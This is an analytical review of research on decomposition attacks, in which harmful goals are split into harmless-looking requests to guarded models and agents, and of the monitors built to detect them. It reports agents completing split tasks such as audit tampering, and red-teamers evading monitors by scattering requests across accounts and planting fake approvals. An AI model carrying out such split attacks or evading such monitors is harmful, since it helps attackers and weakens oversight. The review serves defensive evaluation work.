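Brown and colleagues measure misuse uplift, which is how much the attacker's score exceeds that of the weak, unguarded model alone. If that model already completes 95% of the tasks in a test set, help from a guarded model can add at most 5 percentage points. Many jailbreak test sets leave little room to measure uplift because their answers are often easy to find on the web, and open-weight models can already do most of the harder tasks in HarmBench, a widely used public set.

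Other test sets contain questions that need specialist knowledge but that leading models don't refuse. One is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. An attacker has no reason to split a question that the model will answer whole. When Brown and colleagues split WMDP's biology questions, the attacker did worse than by asking them directly.

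Tests of agents can have the same problem. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 99 tasks in which the user means harm, taken from an earlier benchmark, OpenAgentSafety. The agent completed 58.6% of them and refused only 24.2%, so splitting the tasks could prevent few refusals.

A useful task must therefore be too hard for the attacker's own model, and guarded models must reliably refuse it when it is submitted as a single request. Few tasks meet both conditions. Brown and colleagues also tried starting from difficult mathematics questions and from standard jailbreak requests, but neither source produced a question that met both.

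### Fifty biology questions

Their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), dates from 2025 and they have revised it since. GPT-4.1 wrote candidate questions modelled on WMDP's, and each had to meet three criteria:

- *Correctness.* Strong models agree on the right answer.
- *Harmfulness.* Models with safety training refuse the question.
- *Difficulty.* A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, does no better than guessing.

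Only 50 biology questions were kept, from 4,800 candidates by one count, or 7,500 by adding up the three rounds of generation that Brown and colleagues describe. That is about 1% or less. A separate cybersecurity set has only 15 questions and showed a smaller uplift, partly because models refuse fewer cybersecurity questions.

Some of the benchmark's results follow from how its questions were filtered. The questions were chosen because models refused them, so a guarded model should score close to zero when asked directly. Agreement among models is also a weaker check than an expert's review, since models may share the same mistake.

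### How much GPT-5 helped

With Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker's own model, the results for GPT-5 were as follows. The last row is there for comparison.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 directly | 1.3% |
| Most successful jailbreak tested | 18.7% |
| Decomposition | 45–51% |
| Guessing among four options | 25% |

The first two scores are below the guessing rate because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A real attacker could still guess when the model refused, and would get about a quarter of the questions right, so the gap between 1.3% and 51% greatly exaggerates what decomposition adds.

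The weak model working alone is a better baseline. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 28–33% when it split the question, answered the parts and combined the answers itself. Subtracting that from 45–51% gives an uplift of roughly 12 to 23 percentage points.

The set is also small, with only 50 questions, so a score near 48% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Decomposition still scores above guessing, but the margin is too wide to distinguish 45% from 51%. Repeated runs on the same questions would reduce the noise in the model's answers but would not show how it would do on other questions.

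The comparison with jailbreaks is also weak because every method was limited to 12 calls to the guarded model, and Brown and colleagues shortened the jailbreak methods to fit. PAIR, for example, had six parallel streams of two attempts each, whereas a similar attack in AI4I's campaign could rewrite a prompt up to 12 times in each of eight streams. A persistent jailbreaker would probably score higher than 18.7%, though the extra attempts would also give a filter more chances to detect the attack.

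There is good evidence that the uplift comes from the guarded model's answers, not from the weak model reasoning in smaller steps. Accuracy improved with the number of parts a question was split into when GPT-4.1, the guarded model, answered them, but not when the weak model answered them itself. The more effective attacks therefore also give defenders more requests to detect.

### A better free model changes the result

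BSD's questions are difficult for a model with 7 billion parameters, but much less so for larger ones that anyone can download. Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with several of these in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Three of them gave these results on the biology questions:

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With GPT-5's help | With Gemini 2.5's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
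| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Qwen2.5-72B alone scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5's help, so an attacker who wanted answers to these questions would have done better to download the larger model than to split them into permissible requests. GPT-5's help did not measurably improve Qwen3-235B's score.

Llama's large uplift is partly an artefact, because it scored only 34% alone after refusing to answer many of the questions. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals with modest further training, so a fair baseline would use a version of Llama without them.

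Uplift also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, so it can fall even if the guarded model's defences do not improve. Developers who report uplift should name the weak model they used and repeat the test when a better one becomes freely available.

Brown and colleagues argue that the benchmark remains useful even if open-weight models catch up, because a small model can stand in for a person without expertise and a guarded service may still offer faster hardware or better tools. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test either. People can look things up, notice that an answer makes no sense and ask a follow-up question, and the attack included none of these steps.

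### Can a filter recognise the parts?

BSD also tests detection. Brown and colleagues gave a filter prompts derived from BSD questions, labelled harmful, and prompts derived from WMDP questions, labelled harmless. They measured the filter by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

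| Filter | AUC on jailbreak prompts | AUC on split requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on a fifth of the prompts | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training helped, but split requests remained harder to recognise than jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 is a small open-weight filter, so a commercial filter might recognise both more reliably.

The labels make these figures hard to apply to a real service, because a split request counts as harmful based on the question it came from, even though the request itself may be acceptable. GPT-4.1 also wrote the BSD questions but not the WMDP ones, so the trained filter may have learned differences in topic or wording that are unrelated to intent, in which case 0.76 is too optimistic. However, the harmless prompts also concern hazardous subjects, and ordinary traffic would be easier to tell apart from the harmful requests.

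What an AUC of this size means for users is clearer from the false alarms. In one test, one request in ten was harmful, and the filter's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of those. Only 15.6% of its flags were then correct. For 1,000 requests this works out as follows:

- 100 requests are harmful, and the filter flags 90 of them.
- 90 correct flags are 15.6% of the total, so there are about 577 flags.
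- The other 487 flags fall on the 900 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of about 54%.

No service could block half of its harmless requests on these subjects.

An attacker can send many harmless requests among the harmful ones, which lowers the share of flags that are correct. When one request in a hundred was harmful, that share fell to 1.5%. The AUC doesn't change, because each prompt gets the same score as before.

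Refusing some of the parts may still help the defender, because an attacker who tries to jailbreak a refused part has to send the kind of prompt that filters detect more easily. On a separate set of 126 easier questions, trying to jailbreak the refused parts raised the success rate of decomposition from 84% to 87%.

### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues then tried a stateful defence that works in four steps:

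1. A filter gives each of a user's requests a score for how harmful it looks.
2. The system keeps the highest-scoring requests in a buffer.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the buffer and decides whether the pattern suggests misuse.
4. If it does, the system refuses the user's later requests.

A simpler monitor would read only the latest requests. Brown and colleagues assume that about 30 fit into its input, so an attacker could push the harmful ones out by sending enough harmless ones in between. The buffer avoids this as long as the parts of an attack look slightly more suspicious than the harmless requests around them. If an attacker made them look less suspicious than ordinary biology questions, the buffer would fill with those questions instead.

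The benefit depended on the model that read the buffer. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard 3, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Recognising a pattern across requests probably takes more reasoning than a small filter can do.

The buffer also held up better when the attacker added harmless requests. These figures are for thresholds that catch 90% of the harmful cases:

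| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Correct flags, single requests | Correct flags, with buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

Even with the buffer, more than four in five flags were wrong. The paper calls this share the false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless users who are flagged. An operator would need that figure too, and the published table does not give it.

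The last row is hard to interpret because Brown and colleagues describe user histories of 10 to 400 requests, and if only 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, most histories of that length would contain none. The safest reading is that remembering suspicious requests helps, but these tests don't establish how much. A system this inaccurate might be good enough for choosing accounts to review more closely, but if it cut users off automatically, as it is designed to, most of the people it cut off would be innocent.

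The test assumes that the service can link all of a user's requests, even across sessions. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) does not assume a shared history and instead searches a wider store for related requests, while *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines what any defence can achieve if the attacker's identities cannot be linked. Other researchers have built dedicated monitors for the same task.

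### Split tasks for agents that use tools

A decomposition attack on an agent can do harm without anyone assembling answers, because the agent can act. Each request can make a small change to a file or database, and together the changes can do harm. Kothamasu and colleagues published DecompBench, a benchmark that tests this, in June 2026 and revised it in October.

The revised benchmark has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. They are set in a simulated workplace with a code repository, a database, file storage and colleagues played by language models. In the June version, tampering with audit records and financial crime made up almost half of the tasks.

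Kothamasu and colleagues generate each task from a graph of abstract steps, with links showing which steps need the results of others, so the task has separable parts from the start. A language model rejects scenarios that it rates infeasible or unrealistic, and GPT-4o writes the task and then splits it into subtasks. The 253 tasks have three to nine subtasks each, about six on average, for a total of 1,522.

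Three guard models (safety filters that anyone can download) checked whether each subtask looked harmless by itself. They passed 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks on average. One person labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks, and the guard models agreed with those labels 95% to 99% of the time. This is limited evidence that the guard models can tell harmless subtasks from harmful ones. If nearly all of the subtasks look harmless, a filter that passed everything would agree with the person almost as often.

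A 97% pass rate per subtask also means a lower pass rate for a whole attack. If subtasks were flagged independently, all parts of a six-part task would pass 0.97⁶ ≈ 83% of the time, so a filter that blocked flagged subtasks would interrupt about one attack in six. In practice, flags may cluster on the same tasks, and the attacker could reword the part that failed.

### How the agents behaved

Each agent received every task twice, once whole and once as a series of subtasks. In the split version, the testers cleared the conversation after every subtask, so the agent could learn about earlier steps only from what it had left in the workplace. An attack counted as successful only if it met all of the task's checkpoints. Programs checked concrete results, such as a changed record, and a language model judged qualities such as whether a document was convincing.

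The first, second and last agents in the table had three runs each, and the others had one. The final column is the remainder after successes and refusals.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split | Failed without refusing, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
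| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Splitting the tasks removed most of the refusals for every agent. A task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its subtasks, so the refusal rates per subtask are even lower. If refusals are independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% task refusal rate means it refused about 3% of subtasks, close to the share that the guard models flagged. The agent may have been declining the few subtasks that looked suspicious by themselves, since it could do little else with its history cleared.

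The newer commercial models did better than the older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 percentage points fewer split tasks than GPT-5. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of the 253 tasks, but each model was run only once, so the evidence is limited. Refusals rose by only 7.5 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement came from attacks that failed without an explicit refusal.

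Kothamasu and colleagues class all such failures as failures of capability, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are unlikely to be less capable of these office tasks than GPT-5-mini. They may have worked badly with the testing software or reached its step limit more often. They may also have held back without refusing, for example by honestly labelling an altered record, which would fail the checkpoint for plausibility. The researchers sorted the failures by cause and found that malformed commands and other misuse of the tools were the largest group for four of the seven agents, but no cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures. A developer would need to read the transcripts before claiming the lower success rates as a gain in safety.

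A failed attack may still do damage. Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks but met 61.9% of all checkpoints. When GPT-5-mini failed without refusing, it first went wrong in the last third of the series 57% of the time, after carrying out most of the earlier steps.

### What a weaker agent could do alone

Kothamasu and colleagues checked that the tasks were difficult by giving them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had been removed. In the June version, it completed none of the tasks and met about 6% of the checkpoints. However, the model was given only whole tasks. It might have been able to complete smaller steps, so the test does not establish how much an attacker gains by sending the parts to a guarded agent.

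The other results suggest that the gain may be modest. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that an attacker can run without provider monitoring, completed 53.0% of the split tasks. That is more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 completed, but less than the 64–68% completed by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. DecompBench is therefore better evidence that agents fail to recognise split attacks than that commercial agents make such attacks possible.

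It also did not test any defence designed for them. The guard models judged single subtasks to validate the benchmark, and the agents ran with their default safety settings. Kothamasu and colleagues leave defences to future work.

### Do models and attackers behave this way elsewhere?

*Magnet* (2026) compared harmful goals sent in a single turn, over several turns, and across separate agent sessions. Splitting the goals raised the success rate for many model families, but made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The study covered only two scenarios, and its explanation that these two models balance capability and safety differently is a hypothesis.

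In BSD, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 gave attackers more help than GPT-5 did. Resistance to splitting may depend on the task as much as on the model, so a developer cannot assume that a model that resists it on office tasks will also resist it on biology tasks.

The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on MT-AgentRisk, which has whole and split versions of 365 tasks. Splitting the tasks reduced refusals from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised successful attacks from 32.6% to 48.5%, a much smaller change than on DecompBench. Tasks built to be split are likely to split well, so results on BSD and DecompBench can't show what share of all harmful projects could be divided into harmless-looking parts.

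Real attackers have divided their work in this way. Brown and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in 2025, whose operators broke intrusions into individually plausible requests. Both papers cite the police account of ChatGPT's use before the 2025 Las Vegas explosion. These cases make the threat credible, but they do not validate the test tasks. BSD's attacker starts with a well-posed question and four possible answers, whereas someone attempting a biological attack would have to work out what to ask and then do the laboratory work. DecompBench's attacker already has access to the company's systems, and its tasks are all in English and tied to a handful of programs.

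DecompBench also lacks harmless series of requests that resemble its attacks. An administrator who exports records, edits them and archives a log may be doing routine maintenance, and a monitor that blocked every such series would get a perfect score on the benchmark. Anyone who tests a defence on DecompBench will have to collect those harmless series separately.

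## Trials of monitors that remember earlier requests

A monitor can detect a task split across several requests only if it remembers enough of them. Researchers have tried monitors that remember one conversation, one account, or all the traffic a service receives. Monitors that cover more traffic catch attackers who spread their requests across more conversations or accounts. They also require the service to keep more of its users' conversations, and they compare each user's requests with those of more strangers, some of whom will have asked similar things for innocent reasons.

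As with filters, a key measure of a monitor is its catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026).

### One conversation

Attackers can get past many filters by spreading a request over several messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a finding that human red-teamers succeeded this way more than 70% of the time against defences that stopped over 90% of single-prompt attacks.

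In 2025 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, which judges each request in a session in light of the user's earlier ones. For their dataset, DecomposedHarm, they split harmful agent tasks into sub-tasks that look harmless, and people checked the splits. Mixing in random harmless sub-tasks made the attacks harder to recognise. According to *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the dataset contains 4,641 tasks but no unrelated single requests, which make up much of the traffic on a real service.

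Sun and colleagues also tested a version of this monitor, with a fixed window of recent requests, on a much larger stream of their own. It caught a fairly high share of the attacks but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. Under load, its slowest checks took almost a second. The 10% figure probably overstates how often the original design would flag harmless requests. Chen and colleagues built their monitor for a single user's session, but this stream mixed requests from all users without any account data, so the window would have filled up with requests from different users.

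In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a monitor called TurnGate. Before each reply is sent, TurnGate reads it together with the conversation so far, and blocks the first reply that, combined with earlier ones, would give the user enough to do harm. Blocking any earlier would also stop a chemistry student who asks the first three questions of an attack out of curiosity and then loses interest. To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of attacks that branch into different continuations, closely matched harmless conversations, and labels marking the first turn that enables harm.

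This precision adds a delay, because TurnGate needs the reply before it can decide. A service must either hold the text back or accept, as with an output filter, that the user may see part of it first. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids the wait by judging some answers after delivery and using the verdict when it assesses the user's next message. The justification is that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. That is reasonable early in an attack, but if the last answer completes the capability, the user will already have it when the monitor reaches its verdict.

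TurnGate also depends on the conversation containing everything the attacker needs. If the attacker gets one part from a textbook or a second account, the conversation alone may never contain enough to cause harm.

*Cognitive Firewall* criticises monitors of this kind for reducing a conversation to a single score. The criticism applies most to systems that average the risk over turns, since nine turns with a risk of 0.1 and one with a risk of 0.9 average only 0.18. It applies less to TurnGate, which makes a fresh decision about each reply.

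Long histories cause a different problem. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested monitors on records of AI agents carrying out a bank-transfer task, which the researchers had lengthened artificially. They measured the "suspicion gap":

suspicion gap = average score of malicious records − average score of harmless records

A useful monitor should have a large positive gap. Once the records exceeded 30,000 tokens (somewhat over 20,000 English words), the gap for standard monitors turned negative, meaning they rated harmless records as more suspicious than malicious ones. A long record contains more odd details, and a monitor that reacts to each of them may rate almost any long record as suspicious.

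Yang and colleagues propose using one stage to keep a ledger of what has happened and a second stage to judge the ledger. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* adapts this idea to user requests. A model that is instructed not to make any safety decision converts each request into a short, neutral record of the operation, the objects involved and the effect. The judge reads only these records, so alarming or reassuring wording in the original request should influence it less.

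In that adaptation, the ledger separated requests for parts of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.989. But a simple classifier that only compared words and letter sequences reached 0.986, so the two were easy to tell apart. The judge also received at most four earlier entries, far too few to show whether a ledger helps with the long records that misled the standard monitors.

### One account

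If a monitor's records are deleted when a conversation ends, an attacker can evade it by starting a new conversation. A service can prevent this by linking a user's sessions, which Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses does with a buffer of suspicious requests.

*Magnet* describes a monitor that tracks capability across sessions, based on what the model has produced and what its tool calls have done. It doesn't track intent because users can easily restate an intention in innocent terms. Working malware is still malware, whatever reason the user gave for wanting each part. However, a security tester with a legitimate contract may accumulate the same parts, so this record alone can't distinguish the tester from a criminal.

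Linking sessions also fails if the attacker uses several accounts. *Magnet* cites threat reports of attackers refining malware across multiple accounts, sessions or models. To detect this, a service has to compare requests from different accounts.

### Matching requests by purpose

*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to group similar conversations from different accounts so that staff could look for patterns. One group consisted of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which turned out to be coordinated abuse. In another case, investigators found accounts reselling access to Claude and removed them. Clio analyses conversations after they have taken place, so it can lead to a ban but can't stop Claude from answering.

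TwinGate, from April 2026, does the comparison while the request is waiting. It assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the service has no reliable account, session or network data and must rely on the text alone. It uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts that an encoder treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions. TwinGate measures the similarity of two vectors by their dot product, which here is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

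For each new request, the system takes these steps:

1. A general-purpose encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, produces a vector for the literal meaning. A second encoder, which they trained, produces a vector for the purpose.
2. The system finds the stored request with the most similar literal meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the new request as a repeat and copies the earlier decision.
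3. Otherwise, it compares the purpose vector with those of all stored requests. If any similarity exceeds a second threshold, it blocks the new request.
4. If neither threshold is exceeded, it allows the request.
5. It stores both vectors and the decision for later comparisons.

TwinGate can block a request without having judged any earlier one harmful. It normally lets the first part of an attack through because it has nothing to match it with. It blocks the second part if the trained encoder places it close to the first.

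The repeat check in step 2 is needed because step 3 alone would block the second of two people who ask the same innocent question. Their purpose vectors would be identical, with a similarity of 1. Copying the earlier decision avoids this, but it also copies mistakes. If TwinGate wrongly blocks a question about old household wiring, it will block the next person who asks it in nearly the same words. It will also allow close copies of the first part of an attack if it allowed the original. Sun and colleagues removed duplicates from their test data, so their results don't show how well the repeat check works on a service where many people ask the same things.

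### What asymmetric contrastive learning adds

An ordinary encoder would place the parts of an attack far apart, because a request about searching through folders and one about encrypting files share few words. Sun and colleagues therefore used contrastive learning to train the second encoder to place requests that serve the same harmful purpose close together. This method rewards the encoder for giving similar vectors to items with the same label and dissimilar vectors to items with different labels.

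For a harmful request *i*, the loss that training reduces is

loss*ᵢ* = −(1/|*P*|) Σ*ₚ* log [ exp(*zᵢ*·*zₚ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zᵢ*·*zⱼ*/*T*) ]

Here *z* is a purpose vector, *P* is the set of other requests in the training batch with the same harmful purpose, and *p* runs over that set. The sum in the denominator runs over every other request in the batch, harmful or harmless. The constant *T* controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

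In an invented example, request *i* is compared with one related request and one harmless request, with *T* = 0.1. If both have a similarity of 0.2 to request *i*, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the related request's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the harmless one's to 0, the loss falls to about 0.0003.

The method is asymmetric because the researchers calculate this loss only for harmful requests. Harmless requests appear in the denominator, so training pushes the harmful clusters away from them but never pulls harmless requests towards one another. If it did, harmless requests about coding or writing would also form tight clusters, and step 3 would start to block them. When Sun and colleagues tried a symmetric version, performance collapsed.

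The training data also included each complete harmful request, with the same label as its parts. The complete request links very different parts, because each can move closer to it and so to the others. Leaving out the complete requests made the results substantially worse. The test stream contained only the parts.

### How well TwinGate did

The dataset has about 3.62 million requests. It includes 8,681 harmful tasks, 250,625 harmless tasks split in the same way, and 603,842 unrelated harmless requests. The same three models split the harmful and harmless tasks, so the encoder could not rely on one model's style. Sun and colleagues kept a harmful task only if an automated check gave its combined answers the highest harmfulness rating. They tested TwinGate on tasks absent from training.

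TwinGate caught about 77% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A task counts as caught if the system blocks at least one of its parts. The first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker already had, on average, between one and two answers. Requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one lowered the catch rate to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

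The false-positive rate is probably lower than a real service would see. Sun and colleagues ran the harmless requests through Llama Guard, the same small open-weight filter that appears in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, and discarded everything it flagged. They also drew the harmless tasks from general collections of instructions and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so the encoder may have partly learned to recognise dangerous subjects. Questions from a toxicologist or a locksmith would be a harder test, but the screening probably removed many of these.

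Sun and colleagues then let an automated attacker respond to TwinGate:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 99% |
| Same attacker against TwinGate | 9% |
| Attacker also rewrites every part with another model | 16% |
| Attacker optimises the wording with full access to the trained encoder | 18% |
| Attacker mixes harmless text into the requests | at most 10% |

More attempts did not raise these rates. TwinGate also stores the attacker's failed requests, so each failure gives it another example to compare with later requests. An attacker who worked out the split offline would leave fewer requests for it to store.

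Sun and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for robustness. To avoid a match, each new part must differ from all the earlier ones by a minimum angle, yet still serve the same purpose. If each earlier part rules out a fraction γ of the remaining suitable wordings, finding the *i*th part takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(*i*−1) tries. They conclude that finely split attacks become computationally intractable. But if γ is 0.5, the sixth part takes about 32 tries, which an automated attacker can easily make. If γ is 0.9, it takes about 100,000. Because the argument depends on the size of γ and assumes that each exclusion is roughly independent of the others, the measured success rates are better evidence.

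In another test, attackers planted requests in TwinGate's memory to make it block innocent people. The false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%, even when the attackers knew in advance what other users would ask.

TwinGate's encoders have only around 400 million parameters each, so they can finish while the main model is still processing the prompt. On four graphics processors (GPUs), the system handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99% of checks took less than 0.3 seconds. Language-model filters on the same hardware handled about 200 requests per second.

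Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. One GPU could hold six million stored requests before checks slowed sharply. At 1,700 requests per second, it would fill up in just under an hour, but an attacker can wait for weeks. Sun and colleagues tested such delays by spacing the parts of each attack as far apart as their stream allowed. When they merged similar entries and discarded those that had gone longest without a match, TwinGate worked almost as well with room for only a quarter of the requests. But a month at that rate is about 4.4 billion requests, and storing a quarter of them would need more than 180 times the memory of that GPU. Larger databases exist, but keeping the vectors for that long increases the privacy risk.

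### Clustering transcripts across accounts

TwinGate blocks on a single match between two requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects weaker signals from many accounts and has a language model review them before it blocks anything. Davis Brown also led the work on *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*.

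Brown and colleagues first built an attack to test monitors against. A weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the whole objective and assigns narrow tasks to several GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts, describing each task as ordinary engineering. On a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, the weaker model solved none alone but 37–40% with the agents' help. Some of that gain may come from the software that coordinates the agents. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught nearly all attacks that split a task within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

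Their defence handles each request as follows:

1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the request and its context into a vector. The system adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier transcripts, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
4. The system escalates the request if its own score is fairly high, or if the top scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold.
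5. A language model then reads the request alongside the most suspicious related transcripts and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose four accounts each send a request that scores 0.5, and the standard monitor refuses only scores above 0.9. Each request would pass on its own. If the requests fall into one cluster with a threshold of 1.8, their total score of 2.0 triggers a review.

Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored transcript. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, and the language model slowed only the few that the system escalated.

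The researchers hid 50 distributed attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing transcripts. The table compares the standard monitor with the version with memory. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
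| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Memory helped at every setting, but the false-positive rates are high for a public service. In one of these streams, a rate of 1.47% means that about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations are refused. Attacks on a real service would also be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

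They report that the monitor with memory also catches attacks about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. In that comparison, it caught 85.0% of campaigns, while the standard monitor caught 68.3%. Because a missed campaign counts as its full length, part of the difference in steps comes from catching more attacks, not from catching them sooner.

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the researchers had the monitor check a set of related clusters. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers adopted the rule of keeping only the most suspicious entries.

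Some red-teamers planted fake approvals in their transcripts to deceive the reviewing model. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%), though this count doesn't separate the finished version from earlier ones. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often than expected, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different identities. This may be the more practical benefit, since an automated attacker has to send many variants to find one that works.

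### Comparing the designs

| Monitor | History needed | What it blocks | Harmless traffic used to test it | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecomposedHarm monitor | One session | A request that looks harmful in light of earlier ones | In Sun and colleagues' re-test, screened general requests and split harmless tasks | Fixed splits, with random harmless steps mixed in |
| TurnGate | One conversation and the waiting answer | The first answer that would complete a harmful capability | Harmless conversations closely matched to the attacks | Dataset attacks branch into different continuations |
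| Paranoid Monitors | One long agent record | Nothing directly; it scores the record | Harmless records of a bank-transfer task | No, the records were prepared in advance |
| TwinGate | All requests, without account data | A request close in purpose to any earlier one | Screened general requests and split harmless tasks | Yes, with full access to the encoder |
| Cross-account clustering | Transcripts from all accounts | A request that a model judges part of a campaign | Coding and web-browsing transcripts | Yes, six people over two months |

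The false-positive rates are not directly comparable because TwinGate's 0.2% is a share of requests, while Brown and colleagues count conversations. If errors are independent, a ten-request conversation at TwinGate's rate has about a 2% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, which is within the range for cross-account clustering.

The harmless traffic used to test the two monitors that cover all users does not focus on people with good reasons to request the same things as an attacker. A class of security students working on one exercise from thirty accounts would look much like a distributed campaign. Two strangers with the same worry about their wiring could trigger TwinGate. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, whose first author also led the work on TwinGate, added harmless requests for the same components that attackers seek. Adapted versions of both monitors then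 stopped essentially no attacks within tight limits on false alarms.

A wrong refusal is also harder to explain when it depends on other people's conversations. A user refused by a filter that judges one exchange can rephrase the question or add context. If the monitor refuses a student because of her classmates' requests, she has no way of knowing this, and the service can't show her the evidence without exposing their transcripts.

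The designs differ in what they need to store. Cross-account clustering keeps suspicious transcripts so that the reviewing model can read them. TwinGate can work from vectors alone, which reveal less than the text, but a vector representing a request's purpose is still information about its sender. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles. Stricter identity checks could reduce the number of strangers a service compares, but they would require more personal data and might exclude people who can't or won't provide it.

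Some customers don't allow a service to store their conversations. *Clio* excluded certain accounts from analysis, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A monitor that relies on stored requests would also miss these accounts, so a service that offers such agreements must decide whether to vet those customers in advance or rely on stateless filters for their traffic.

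## Mathematical limits on filtering split tasks

A monitor that fails in a trial may only need better training or a longer memory, or it may lack information that no training could supply. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove when the second problem occurs. Each proof rests on assumptions about the filter, the model and the attacker, and real services meet only some of those assumptions.

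### Judging a text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that look for fixed patterns, such as words on a list, from filters that judge what a text means. If the text is a computer program, the paper takes the text's meaning to be what the program does. Rice's theorem (1953) then rules out a perfect filter, because no algorithm can tell for every possible program whether its behaviour is forbidden.

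Someone could write a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so they don't know whether the program would ever delete anything. A filter that classified every program correctly would have to settle this question and every other one like it.

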